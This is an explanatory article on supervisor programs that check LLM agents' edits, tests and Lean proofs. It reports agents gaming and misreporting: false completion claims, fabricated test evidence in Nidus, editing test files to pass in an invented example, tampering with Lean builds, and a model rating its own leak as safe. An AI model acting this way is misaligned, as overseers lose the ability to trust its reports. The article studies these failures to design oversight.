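# Supervisor-controlled workflows for LLM agents: who edits, who checks and who decides when to stop

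## What is a supervisor-controlled workflow?

In a supervisor-controlled workflow, a language-model agent changes files and an ordinary computer program, the supervisor, determines what happens to the changes. The supervisor starts the agent, runs the checks, keeps the record and ends the run. When the agent reports that it has finished, the supervisor tests that claim. In software the main test is usually a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. In mathematics the test can be Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. Lean's core program, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

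The agent is a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in and produces text, together with software that lets it act. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) defines an LLM agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool might read a file, edit one or run a command. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses Claude Code as its example of a harness, with Claude as the model inside it.

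### The simplest loop

Suppose a task takes far longer than one session with an agent. The cheapest remedy is a very short script:

```
repeat
    reply = ask the agent to continue
until reply reports that the task is done
```

Developers know one family of such scripts as the "Ralph Wiggum" method, which Anthropic mentions in its notes on harness design. Like a supervisor, the script is deterministic, outlives any single session and ends the run, but it checks only a sentence that the agent wrote. It opens no files and runs no tests, so if the agent reports success with half the work missing, the run still ends. The script gives extra turns to an agent that reports it has more to do. Otherwise it changes little, because a coding agent on its own also stops when it reports that it is done. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a loop that ends when the agent tells the user it believes the task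 is complete.

Such a notice is a completion claim, the agent's statement that a task, test or review is done, made before anything else has confirmed it. Anthropic's example is a booking agent that writes that it has booked a flight. Confirming that the reservation exists requires checking the database.

A completion claim is less useful the more often agents make it when it is false. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports an extreme case from 1,750 runs on 50 tasks with four models. One model submitted its work in every trial, but an external check counted only 44% of those trials as successes. Because the model always submitted, a script waiting for its submission could not use it to tell successful trials from failed ones.

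Newer models still have this problem. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests on the same code. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed. When those tests missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Agents are also unreliable when they report what they have read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. By that lenient standard, 67.9% of the runs were incomplete, and in 80.4% of the incomplete runs the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

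So a failed run often looks just like a successful one from outside. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) attributes 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, to false success. This figure covers only agent designs that signal completion explicitly. It matters because a stopping rule has to catch failed runs.

### Four jobs in one agent

An agent that works alone does four jobs. It edits the files. It checks the result, by running tests or by reading its own work over. It decides whether the result is good enough and whether to go on. It also records what happened, in the transcript of the session and in its final message. The supervisor takes over the last three jobs and leaves the editing:

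```
repeat
    the agent edits the files
    verdict = run the checks where the agent cannot interfere
    write the verdict to the record
until the verdict is "pass" or the attempts run out
```

The stopping condition now depends on a result that the supervisor itself produced. The agent can still report that it is done, but that report is only a request for a check. In Jarmak's scheme for managing agent work, a worker's own report can likewise move an attempt only as far as "outcome ready", and completing the job requires independently observed evidence.

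The supervisor runs the checks itself to decide whether to accept an edit, and this run is the binding check. If it passes, the supervisor accepts the edit and saves the files as a checkpoint, which it can restore if a later edit goes wrong. A design may also let the editing agent run the checks while it works. These trial checks can prevent many wasted rounds, but the supervisor doesn't use them to decide whether to accept the edit.

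Some decisions can't be reduced to a rule, such as which lemma a proof should tackle next. A workflow can leave these to a model as long as a program limits the options, sets the order of the steps and can reject the model's choice. *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes a framework for database software whose coordinator is a state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states by fixed rules. It does the work that a human team would give to a scrum master. The paper's stated reason for this design is that such a coordinator "cannot itself drift or be argued out of a step".

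Record-keeping matters a good deal on long runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the harness has to compress or drop the older text, and a verdict from the first hour may be lost. Consort's control loop is code, so this doesn't affect it. Pegden (2026), in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, gives much the same reason for the design of Trellis, a system that turns mathematical papers into Lean. Pegden says that in a workflow made only of prompts, agents could quietly bypass old verdicts on parts of the proof that are still in use. In Trellis, only the supervisor can write to the history of the files.

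*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer-grained version of the same authority. Its system answers questions about code, such as whether a patch will pass its tests. The model proposes entries for a record of evidence, and a deterministic program admits or refuses each one and grades it. The program grades an entry "filled" if it contains only prose, and "cited" if it also has a file and line reference that can be found in the repository. A "cited" grade does not certify that the cited line supports the prose. For the top grade, "witnessed", the program must run the input itself and observe the event. If the model writes that it has reproduced a crash, the entry can be graded no higher than "cited" until the program has reproduced the crash too.

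He et al. call all of this deterministic code the harness, which is a defensible usage. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) requires a harness to have a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, management of what enters the context window, and at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model following instructions. A step limit would satisfy the last requirement. A supervisor must also decide whether to accept the work. It can be part of the harness or a separate program that runs the harness as a command.

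The division is older than language models. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula described how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted source. The receiver publishes a safety policy, the producer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the receiver checks the proof with a simple validator before running the program. The untrusted producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the receiver has to trust only the validator and the soundness of its own policy. The parallel with Lean is close, but the parallel with ordinary software is looser because a test suite checks only some inputs and proves nothing about the rest.

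### Three failures from early experiments

Pegden came to the design of Trellis after simpler schemes had failed in three different ways.

In the simplest failure, the process claimed to have a complete Lean proof when it had none. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, which an author can write wherever a proof is still missing. The Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* describes it as a temporary stand-in, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. The placeholder uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's reference pages. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that the editor shows its marks of success next to a theorem even when a lemma it depends on uses `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas, so this failure is easy to catch if something other than the agent does the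 check. Pegden also lists more devious variants, in which an agent adds unauthorized axioms or tampers with the build environment, and therefore has the supervisor run Lean where the agents cannot reach it.

A perfect check of the proof does not catch the next failure, in which the agents prove something other than the theorem in the paper. Even with strong agents, Pegden often found that one unfaithful definition, buried deep in the files, had changed the meaning of every target theorem. One early target concerned the maximum size of a family of objects. If a definition in such a project let "maximum" mean "some size that occurs", the theorem might become trivial, and Lean would correctly accept the trivial proof. The Lean reference separates the validity of a proof from the meaning of its statement, and the kernel checks only validity. In Necula's terms, the validator works but the policy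 is wrong. Accepting work that passes the checks but does not meet the real requirement is called false acceptance. Pegden's remedy is to lock an approved set of Lean statements before the proving starts.

Once those two problems were solved, lack of progress replaced false results as the main risk. An agent would report that it had reduced the problem to one lemma, then to another, without ever doing the essential mathematics. In one experiment, a single file grew to thousands of lines in which nearly every lemma derived its conclusion from an unproved hypothesis. Over roughly 150 cycles, the agent renamed and repackaged that hypothesis without ever reducing the set of open assumptions.

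This failure is harder to catch than it looks, because the individual lemmas need not contain any error. "If H, then the theorem" can be valid, and so can "if H′, then H". A supervisor that checks only whether each edit compiles will accept such steps for as long as the agent supplies them. Counting lines does not help much, because repackaging adds lines. Neither does counting `sorry` placeholders, because a single `sorry` can replace the proof of any theorem, so the count can stay at one throughout the run. A limit on the number of cycles would have ended the run, but it would also cut off a legitimate proof that needed more of them. That would weaken the workflow's liveness, the property that legitimate work eventually gets accepted. Pegden instead requires every accepted step to make the argument more detailed in a way that renaming cannot imitate.

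### What counts as verification

In writing about agents, "verification" often means any second look at the work. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a stricter usage. It criticizes ReAct, the common agent design in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. In ReAct, one model picks the strategy, chooses and formats each action, and judges whether the result is good enough, and no component outside the loop can reject the output. Afoud and Wu set four conditions that an act must meet to count as verification.

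*Externality* requires that the verdict come from a component other than the one that produced the work. Program logic and a separate model both qualify. A fresh call to the same model with restricted input also qualifies, though more doubtfully. Afoud and Wu used the same model for both roles in their pilot study and concede that this met the condition as worded but defeated its purpose, because the checker shared the producer's blind spots.

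*Authority* requires the controlling program to enforce the verdict. A critic is a separate model that examines the work and returns findings to the editing agent. A critic alone does not meet this requirement, because the agent can ignore its findings, however good they are.

*Pairing* requires each check to compare the work against exactly one level of the specification. Afoud and Wu illustrate it with a bug report that timestamps lose their timezone offset. The top level is the report and a failing test. The middle level is a plan to change both the code that writes timestamps and the code that reads them so that both carry the offset. The bottom level is the individual edits, each with its own tests. Suppose every edit passes its own tests, but three older tests fail in the full suite. The fault is then in the plan rather than in any single edit, so the controller sends the work back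 to the plan, and the agent redoes only the edits that depend on the part of the plan that changed.

*Bounded termination* limits the number of rejections at each level. When the allowed rejections run out, the system abstains by reporting that it did not succeed and which level failed. For example, it might report that the patch for the second edit would not apply.

Pairing is the most demanding of the four conditions and has the least evidence behind it. The timestamp case is only a design, and the pilot, which used question answering instead of code, left out the middle level. A supervisor that reruns the whole test suite after every edit can satisfy the other three conditions, but its rejections will show only that something broke, not whether the edit or the plan was at fault.

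Afoud and Wu also distinguish three devices that a controller may use, including gates and judges. A gate is a check written as ordinary program logic, such as a compiler or a test run. It needs no model calls and returns the same result for the same input, but that result can be wrong because a gate passes any fault that its rule does not cover. A judge is a model that answers one question no gate can decide. Its answer is binding because the controller enforces it, not because anyone assumes that the model is reliable. For example, the search for `sorryAx` is a gate, while a judge or a person must decide whether a Lean statement matches the paper's meaning.

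A guard keeps the loop in order. It might refuse to run the same action twice or cut a long output short, but it doesn't check whether anything is correct. The verified versions in the pilot had both guards and gates, so Afoud and Wu cannot tell how much of the improvement came from verification.

Some checks can move from the judge to a gate. During the pilot, an agent returned a literal placeholder instead of an answer. All seven answer gates let it through, but a judge caught it. Adding a gate for this error took three lines of code. Afoud and Wu recommend running a judge while building the system, adding a gate for each error the judge catches repeatedly, and keeping the judge at run time for questions of meaning, such as whether a patch fixes the reported issue or only the test that came with it.

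## Why not let the agent check its own work?

Telling the agent to check its own work before it stops is simpler than building a supervisor or paying to run a critic, and there is a good case for it. The agent already has the task, its own edits and the output of every command it ran in its context, so nobody has to brief it. The check also takes little extra computation, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse the computation stored for the earlier text, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) mention in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

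Agents also often fix the errors they find. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows two runs in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 had to save a network's links in a required direction. In the run without extra instructions, it inspected its files and counted the rows but missed the direction requirement. In the other run, which added one paragraph telling it to test its work, it reread the rule, corrected the file and passed.

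Jarmak cites a 2023 experiment in which models tried to correct their own reasoning without any outside information. They often failed and sometimes did worse than before. A coding agent can get outside information by running the program and reading the result, so the finding may not apply to it.

### Seventeen ways to arrange a check

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 designs on seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They used 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing bugs from real reports. Each model had three tries at each task, and an automatic grader scored the final files. With no added verification, the models succeeded in 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench trials and 70.9% of the SWE-bench trials. The team chose the tasks for their spread of difficulty, so the differences between designs are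 more informative than the absolute scores.

In the baseline runs, agents rarely checked their work as they went. On Terminal-Bench, they ran a recognized checking command after only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns, depending on the model, before the next edit or the end of the run. Counting checks made in the same turn as the edit raises the range to 7.3% to 16.5%. A low rate can be reasonable when a change only works as a whole. An agent that edits ten files one after another and then runs the tests once has checked after only one edit in ten. But mistakes can pile up before the tests run.

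The designs fall into four layers. *Initial instructions* tell the agent at the start to run what it builds, read the output and fix any defects. *Execution-time reminders* repeat the request during the work, at most four times. *Completion prompts* are messages the harness sends when the agent tries to stop. Zhang and colleagues call them completion gates, but "prompts" is more accurate because the harness runs no check of its own. *Independent review* adds a critic, which was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a fairly cheap model. The critic started in a fresh context and was allowed to run its own tests on the agent's files but not to change them.

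Gains in the table are percentage points, averaged over the seven models. Costs are multiples of the baseline and include the critic and any revisions.

| Layer | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders (3 designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
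| Completion prompts (8 designs) | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 for rejections | 1.48–1.56 for rejections |
| Independent review (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

The first two layers are worth having because they cost almost nothing and sometimes save money, but their effect varies a lot by model. The same instruction in the system prompt (the standing text a harness gives a model) raised MiniMax-M2.5's SWE-bench score by 12.6 points and lowered Qwen3.8-Max's by 2.3.

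A reminder also can't ensure that the agent checks the right thing. One task asked for a faster version of a database query. After several reminders, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its version returned identical results and that the time had dropped from four minutes to under a second, which it reported as a speedup of about 320 times. But it had compared its query only with the slow original. The grader required a time within 5% of a reference solution's, and the agent's query took about a third longer than the reference.

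### Whether the agent follows the instruction

In *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents*, Zhu, Tong and Ren (2026) measured how much a single instruction affects when an agent tests its work. They gave five Qwen models a simulated gas-processing line whose outlet pressure was too low. Each model could adjust a valve or ask the simulator to test the design. In every run, the model could see whether the design had changed since the last test. In half the runs, the prompt also required a new test after each change to a design that had failed its last one.

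With that instruction, the models retested after their first change, before making another, in 94 of 120 runs, compared with 32 without it. Successful runs rose from 35 to 95. Part of that rise is due to how success was defined. A run succeeded only if a new simulation confirmed the repair, so a model that fixed the valve but never retested it counted as a failure.

The effect also depended on the model. The largest model, qwen3.5-397b-a17b, retested in 21 of 24 runs with the instruction and in none without it. A smaller model, qwen3.5-35b-a3b, did not follow the instruction in 23 of 24 runs and never succeeded. If a program ran the simulation after every edit, retesting would not depend on the model following the instruction. Zhu and colleagues did not test such a program and leave that comparison to future work.

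### A false rejection and a real review

The most effective completion prompt in Zhang and colleagues' comparison read, "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete," although no such pass had taken place. The harness sent this message regardless of the state of the files, and it accepted the agent's next attempt to stop. The best version also sent the message if the agent was still working after 80% of the time limit. This version gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench.

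In the version that waited for the agent to stop before sending the rejection message, a typical run continued for another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model, and agents changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs that received the message. A milder request to look over the changes led to only 4 to 6 more steps. The extra work explains why the rejection designs cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times the baseline. Every agent that stopped received the message, including those whose work was already correct. A supervisor that actually checked the work would request rework only when a check had failed.

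Independent review gained more on Terminal-Bench, where its best design added 9.5 points. On SWE-bench, the best review design effectively tied with the best completion prompt, leading by only 0.4 points, or two or three trials out of roughly 600. Review has a clearer advantage in cost, adding at most a quarter on Terminal-Bench and almost nothing on SWE-bench.

These averages combine models with very different results. On SWE-bench, review raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's score by 13.8 to 20.7 points, but GLM-5.2's by at most 5.7. GLM-5.2 gained more from the false rejections, which raised its score by 9.2 to 13.8 points.

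Zhang and colleagues also asked people to compare games, 3D scenes and other visual work with the baseline versions, without telling them which was which. Instructions and reminders did slightly worse than the baseline, and rechecking before the end did slightly better. For the four review designs, wins exceeded losses by an average of 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points. But much of that lead came from Qwen3.8-Max, for which the margin was 71 to 92 points. Without that model, the four averages drop to between about 4 and 13 points.

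### What the critic caught

One Terminal-Bench task, regex-log, requires a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds dates in log lines that also contain an IP address. Working alone, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that passed all 39 of its own tests, and reported that it had finished. The grader rejected the pattern, which found a date only if the address came before it. The test lines that Zhang and colleagues print all use that order. The agent had built the same assumption into its code and its tests, so more tests of the same kind would also have passed.

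In another run, a critic read the task and the changes, then tested the agent's pattern on the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1". The pattern matched nothing, so the critic sent this example back to the agent, which produced a pattern that passed after several failed attempts.

MiniMax-M2.5 also found the flaw without a second model, which weakens the case as evidence for using one. In a third run, it received the false rejection and ran 26 more tests without a failure before it tried a line with the date first. So the agent could find the mistake but needed a reason to keep looking. The critic found it more directly because it worked from the requirements and hadn't written a pattern itself.

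In another task, the agent had to write a Python copy of a program in COBOL, an old business language. Qwen3.7-Max compared the two programs on valid and invalid transactions and found no differences. The critic then tried a payment larger than the balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL format had no room for, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the error, fixed it and passed. In the baseline run, the agent had declared success but failed the task.

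Keeping the critic from editing also has a safety benefit, because agents sometimes damage good work while checking it. On a task to set up a code server, a prompt to recheck led Kimi-K2.7-Code to publish test content to the branches it was supposed to deliver. It left the content there and failed, whereas the baseline run restored the required files and passed. A correct criticism can also come too late. In one GLM-5.2 run, the critic confirmed a real defect, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent could finish a repair.

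Zhang and colleagues' results support separating the maker from the checker, but they do not measure deterministic gates. None of the 17 designs has a program that runs a fixed test and refuses the work until it passes. The agent rechecks its own work in response to the completion prompts, and the reviewer is a model. Evidence for the value of a deterministic gate therefore has to come from experiments that enforce one. If the reviewer objected, the agent revised its work and the harness accepted the next version without another review. Allowing a second round of review raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 65.6%, although it lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's score.

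The critic had a fresh context and much more demanding instructions than the agent, and it was a different model. Zhang and colleagues changed all of these at once, so we can't tell from their comparison how much each contributed to the critic's usefulness.

### Lenient judgement

Khullar and colleagues looked at context separately by asking ten models to rate the same work in different positions in a conversation. In the neutral arrangement, a user presented code in a new conversation and asked how good it was. In the others, the code appeared in the model's own previous reply, or the model wrote and rated it within a single reply.

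For code fixes, they compared the ratings with the results of real tests using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct fix receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. Most of the drop came from faulty fixes, whose ratings rose more than those of correct ones. A supervisor that relied on these ratings would therefore accept more bad work.

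The bias also affected judgements of safety. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code repositories to encourage insecure changes, then took the cases where a model had complied and asked it whether to approve the change. In one setting, approval was five times more likely when the model saw the change as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Shifts towards a higher risk rating for its own actions were five to ten times less common.

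Telling a model that it wrote the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The position of the work in the conversation mattered far more, and extra reasoning did not reliably help. An easy remedy is therefore to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for the check there. This can remove most of the leniency without a second model, but it leaves the shared blind spots that Afoud and Wu found in their pilot.

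Developers can easily miss this bias. In the experiments, it was often weak or absent when a model rated somebody else's code, even when that code appeared in the same position in the conversation. A checker that scores 0.99 on a fixed set of examples may therefore perform worse in use. The experiments used short, simple prompts and models that are now more than a year old, so the size of the bias in long sessions with current agents is uncertain.

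### Reports based on the wrong evidence

Even a strict judge goes wrong if it has false information about the work. *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything* (2026), a developer's account, describes a system that instructed agents not to commit code (save it to the project's history) until the tests passed. One agent completed most of its to-do list but reached its turn limit before writing any tests, so it committed nothing. The system then deleted the agent's working copy. When the developer resumed the task, the agent found a clean copy of the project and a nearly finished list. It postponed one item, ticked off the last and reported success, although the branch contained no changes.

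Jarmak writes that the agent's "done" was "true about its context and false about the repository". The list and the clean copy seemed to confirm each other, but both came from the same failed attempt. If the agent had reviewed its work again, it would have started from the same misleading list. Jarmak recommends using a reviewer that starts from the acceptance criteria and the actual files, and recording the project's state before and after each attempt. A few lines of code comparing those two states would have shown that nothing had changed.

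The developer's repairs mostly follow this logic. The system now commits partial work when a task fails, keeps the working copy for inspection and gives each attempt its own record. The developer also told resumed agents to compare the branch with the list before continuing. That should help, but it again depends on the agent following the prompt.

False reports of this kind are common enough to matter in ordinary use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent misreported its work, usually by claiming success too early. Such misreports made up a growing share of the episodes up to April 2026, even as the overall rate of problems fell.

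Among problems whose outcome the log showed, the agent fixed 91.49% after the developer objected and corrected only 2.99% on its own. The second figure understates self-correction, because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer complained, which usually excluded mistakes the agent caught first. The differences between kinds of error are more informative. For malformed commands, wrong paths and similar slips, the self-correction rate was 20.21%, which they attribute to the immediate error messages. Agents seem to correct themselves more readily when something outside them reports the failure.

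### What the judge can see

Handing the decision to another model does not help if that model can't observe success either. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups. A program on a network that the agent could not reach simulated the visitors and counted the sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

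Park and Choi compared three rules for deciding which changes to keep. The first relied on the agent's own report. It accepted every change and lost 19% of the best result it had reached, partly because it was designed to accept any edit the agent gave a reason for. The second used a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts, and was told to reject by default. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups went up, and it ended with more sign-ups than the first rule.

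This was a small pilot with an artificial target. The simulated visitors responded according to a fixed formula based on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether it had a clear sign-up button. The judge could see all of these in the files, but not how much each one counted. When Park and Choi gave the same judge a task whose success could be read directly from the files, it stopped accepting changes that made the result worse. Much programming work is closer to the second task, which may help explain why a cheap critic did so well in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

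## How does one cycle of work and checking run?

A cycle starts from the last accepted checkpoint and ends with a new one or a return to the old one. In full, the supervisor's loop runs like this:

```
choose a task and list the files that may change
repeat, up to the attempt limit
    give the agent a copy of the checkpoint, the task and the last error
    edit = every difference between the agent's copy and the checkpoint
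    if edit touches a file that is not on the list
        verdict = "forbidden change"
    otherwise
        apply edit to a clean copy of the checkpoint
        verdict = result of the binding check on the clean copy
    record the edit, the exact files and the verdict
    if verdict is "pass": save the clean copy as the new checkpoint and stop
    if verdict is "could not run": stop and report a fault in the checks
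    discard the edit and keep the details of the failure as the last error
report that the task is unfinished
```

The list of permitted files has to exist before the agent starts, because afterwards it is harder to tell a necessary change from a convenient one. Some systems list the forbidden files instead. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), for example, gives each task a forbidden list that covers the checking code, its reference data and the settings that decide which tests run. A list of permitted files protects better against new files, which the author of a forbidden list might not anticipate. The Python test tool pytest, for instance, automatically loads files named `conftest.py`, which can change how the tests behave.

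The supervisor compares files to find out what the agent changed, without asking the agent. The comparison has to include new and deleted files, and if nothing changed, the supervisor should record an empty edit.

The supervisor looks for forbidden changes before it runs any tests, since a pass means little if the agent has rewritten the tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues end the whole run if there is a forbidden change. The algorithm above only uses up one attempt, which allows for accidents such as a formatting tool rewriting every file in the project.

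The binding check needs a clean copy. In the agent's working folder, a test may pass only because the agent installed a package or created a data file that isn't part of the edit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an even stricter check to score patches for an experiment in *LoopSkill*. They saved each patch as a set of differences from a fixed starting version, restored the official test files, and ran the tests once in a prepared environment with no network.

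Discarding a failed edit gives the next attempt a known starting point but throws away partial progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave the rejected files in place, so the next attempt builds on them. A compromise is to restore the checkpoint and give the agent its rejected edit as a patch, which it can reuse or ignore.

### When the check itself fails

Most checks have two outcomes, but a supervisor needs a third for when the check could not run. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of an agent that must write a file in JSON, a common format for structured data. If the agent's file is malformed, the supervisor should return the error and let the agent try again. If the malformed file is the checker's own reference data, the agent has no permitted way to repair it, so the run should stop.

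The two errors can look the same, but they differ in who was responsible for the file. The list of forbidden files already contains that information. A missing or empty file that the agent was supposed to produce therefore counts as a fault in the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 24 checkers in their own catalogue that broke this rule. When an agent produced broken JSON, the run ended, even though the checker had the error message that the agent needed.

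### An invented example

In this invented example, a small library has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text such as "29 February 2024" into a date. A bug gives every February 28 days. Of the project's 40 tests, 37 pass. The three that fail use 29 February in the leap years 2024, 2000 and 2400. The agent may change only `dates.py`, and the supervisor allows five attempts.

On its first attempt, the agent adds a rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100. It tries the 2024 date, sees that it works and reports that it has fixed the bug. The supervisor runs all 40 tests, and the dates in 2000 and 2400 still fail. The supervisor then restores the checkpoint and sends the agent the two error messages and the rejected patch.

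On the second attempt, the agent edits `test_dates.py` so that those two tests expect an error. It then reports that all the tests pass, which is true in its own folder. The supervisor finds the test file among the changes and rejects the edit without running anything.

On the third attempt, the agent adds the missing exception that a year divisible by 400 is a leap year. All 40 tests pass, and the supervisor saves a new checkpoint.

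| Attempt | Agent's claim | Files changed | Hash of the files | Binding check | Supervisor's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | `a41c…` | 37 pass, 3 fail | Use as checkpoint |
| 1 | Bug fixed | `dates.py` | `7be2…` | 38 pass, 2 fail | Restore `a41c…`, return both errors |
| 2 | Bug fixed, all tests pass | `dates.py`, `test_dates.py` | `c90d…` | Not run | Restore `a41c…`, name the forbidden file |
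| 3 | Bug fixed, all tests pass | `dates.py` | `1f58…` | 40 pass | Save `1f58…` as checkpoint |

The table includes the agent's claims only for the record. Bhardwaj and colleagues also store the agent's account of its work, and no rule in their procedure uses it. Each entry in their record includes a hash of the previous entry, so anyone who replays the record can detect later changes to old entries.

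A repair can break something else, so the supervisor reruns the 37 tests that had already passed. If the agent had treated every fourth year as a leap year, the three failing tests would have passed. But one of the 37 checks that the function rejects 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, and that test would have failed.

### Tying a pass to the exact files

If the agent could tidy up `dates.py` after the third check but before the supervisor saved it, the record would show 40 passes for a version of the file that no longer existed. The change might be harmless, but nobody would have tested it.

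The hashes in the table prevent this. A content hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and with a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code, identifies each commit by a hash. The supervisor computes the hash of the files it checks, stores it with the verdict, and accepts the files only if their hash still matches when it saves them.

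*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow used at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product. The workflow can close a piece of work only if every required claim has a passing record for the current version. In one episode, the workflow recorded at 14:16 that a version had passed its tests and was running correctly in the test environment. At 14:59, a review led to a new commit, which cancelled the earlier approval and test evidence. An hour later, the reviewing agent found that the passing automated tests attached to the replacement still referred to an earlier state, so it stopped the process. This single episode doesn't show how often stale results might get through.

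Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, explains that evidence can become outdated through changes to things other than files, including the requirements, the tools, the test environment and any model involved in the check. In the date example, upgrading Python would leave the hash of `dates.py` unchanged, but the 40 passes would have come from tests run on the old version, so the record should also include tool versions. When it is unclear what a result depends on, Koch recommends repeating more of the checks.

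A result can also be current when the supervisor checks it but out of date a moment later, when the change takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) addresses the same problem for permissions, which somebody can withdraw while an agent is still working. Its solution is to check the permission and carry out the action as one indivisible step. A supervisor can do the same by comparing the hash and saving the checkpoint while nothing else can write to the files. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their workflow still leaves a short interval between the comparison and the save.

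Status labels need the same treatment as test results. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) treats "reviewed", "tested" and "ready to merge" as claims until there is fresh evidence that they are true of the current files.

### LoopSkill's acceptance condition

Zhao and colleagues state the full requirement as a formula. In LoopSkill, one agent coordinates the work, another edits and a third reviews. Only a program, the State Gateway, can change the official record of what has happened. It follows this condition:

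```
Accept(m, S_v)  ⇒  Current(v) ∧ Authorized(m) ∧ Bound(r, d, a, q, h)
```

Here *S_v* is the official record at version *v*, and *m* is a proposed change to it, such as marking a task as reviewed. The gateway may accept *m* only if three things are true:

- *Current(v)*: the request refers to the latest version of the record. If two agents both send requests based on version 7 and the gateway accepts one, the record moves to version 8 and the other request fails.
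- *Authorized(m)*: the sender is allowed to make this change. An editing agent can't mark its own work as reviewed.
- *Bound(r, d, a, q, h)*: the evidence all belongs together. The letters stand for the recorded assignment (*r*), the message that sent it to an agent (*d*), the exact files produced (*a*), the report about them (*q*) and an outside observation of the scheduled job that keeps the workflow running (*h*).

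The last requirement catches mix-ups that can look correct in a conversation. A reviewer may have approved a file with the right name but older contents. A retry may have created a second copy of the task, and the copy's report may arrive in place of the original report. LoopSkill keeps separate hashes for each piece of evidence, the complete set of files and the report, so that one can't replace another. A rejected request must leave the official record unchanged.

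A patch can meet the condition and still be wrong, because the gateway checks only whether the evidence concerns the right work. The requirements were also so strict that none of the 19 scored LoopSkill runs in Zhao and colleagues' trial completed the whole procedure.

### Who produces the evidence

Hashes do not help if the agent can write the test result itself. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that keeps a project's requirements, design and test evidence in a single file and checks every proposed change before saving it. Agents from three model families used the system to build the system itself, which grew to 100,000 lines. During that work, an agent submitted evidence for features it had never tested. It set the status to "passed" and entered "governance-audit" in the witness field, which records the source of the result. Gorinevski counts 78 incidents of fabricated evidence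 in all.

To fix this, Nidus now accepts evidence only from a fixed list of witnesses, such as its own test runner or a human reviewer. The server also computes a SHA-256 hash of the test files, so the agent never supplies one. A single command runs the tests, computes the hash and submits the evidence, so the agent cannot submit evidence without running the tests.

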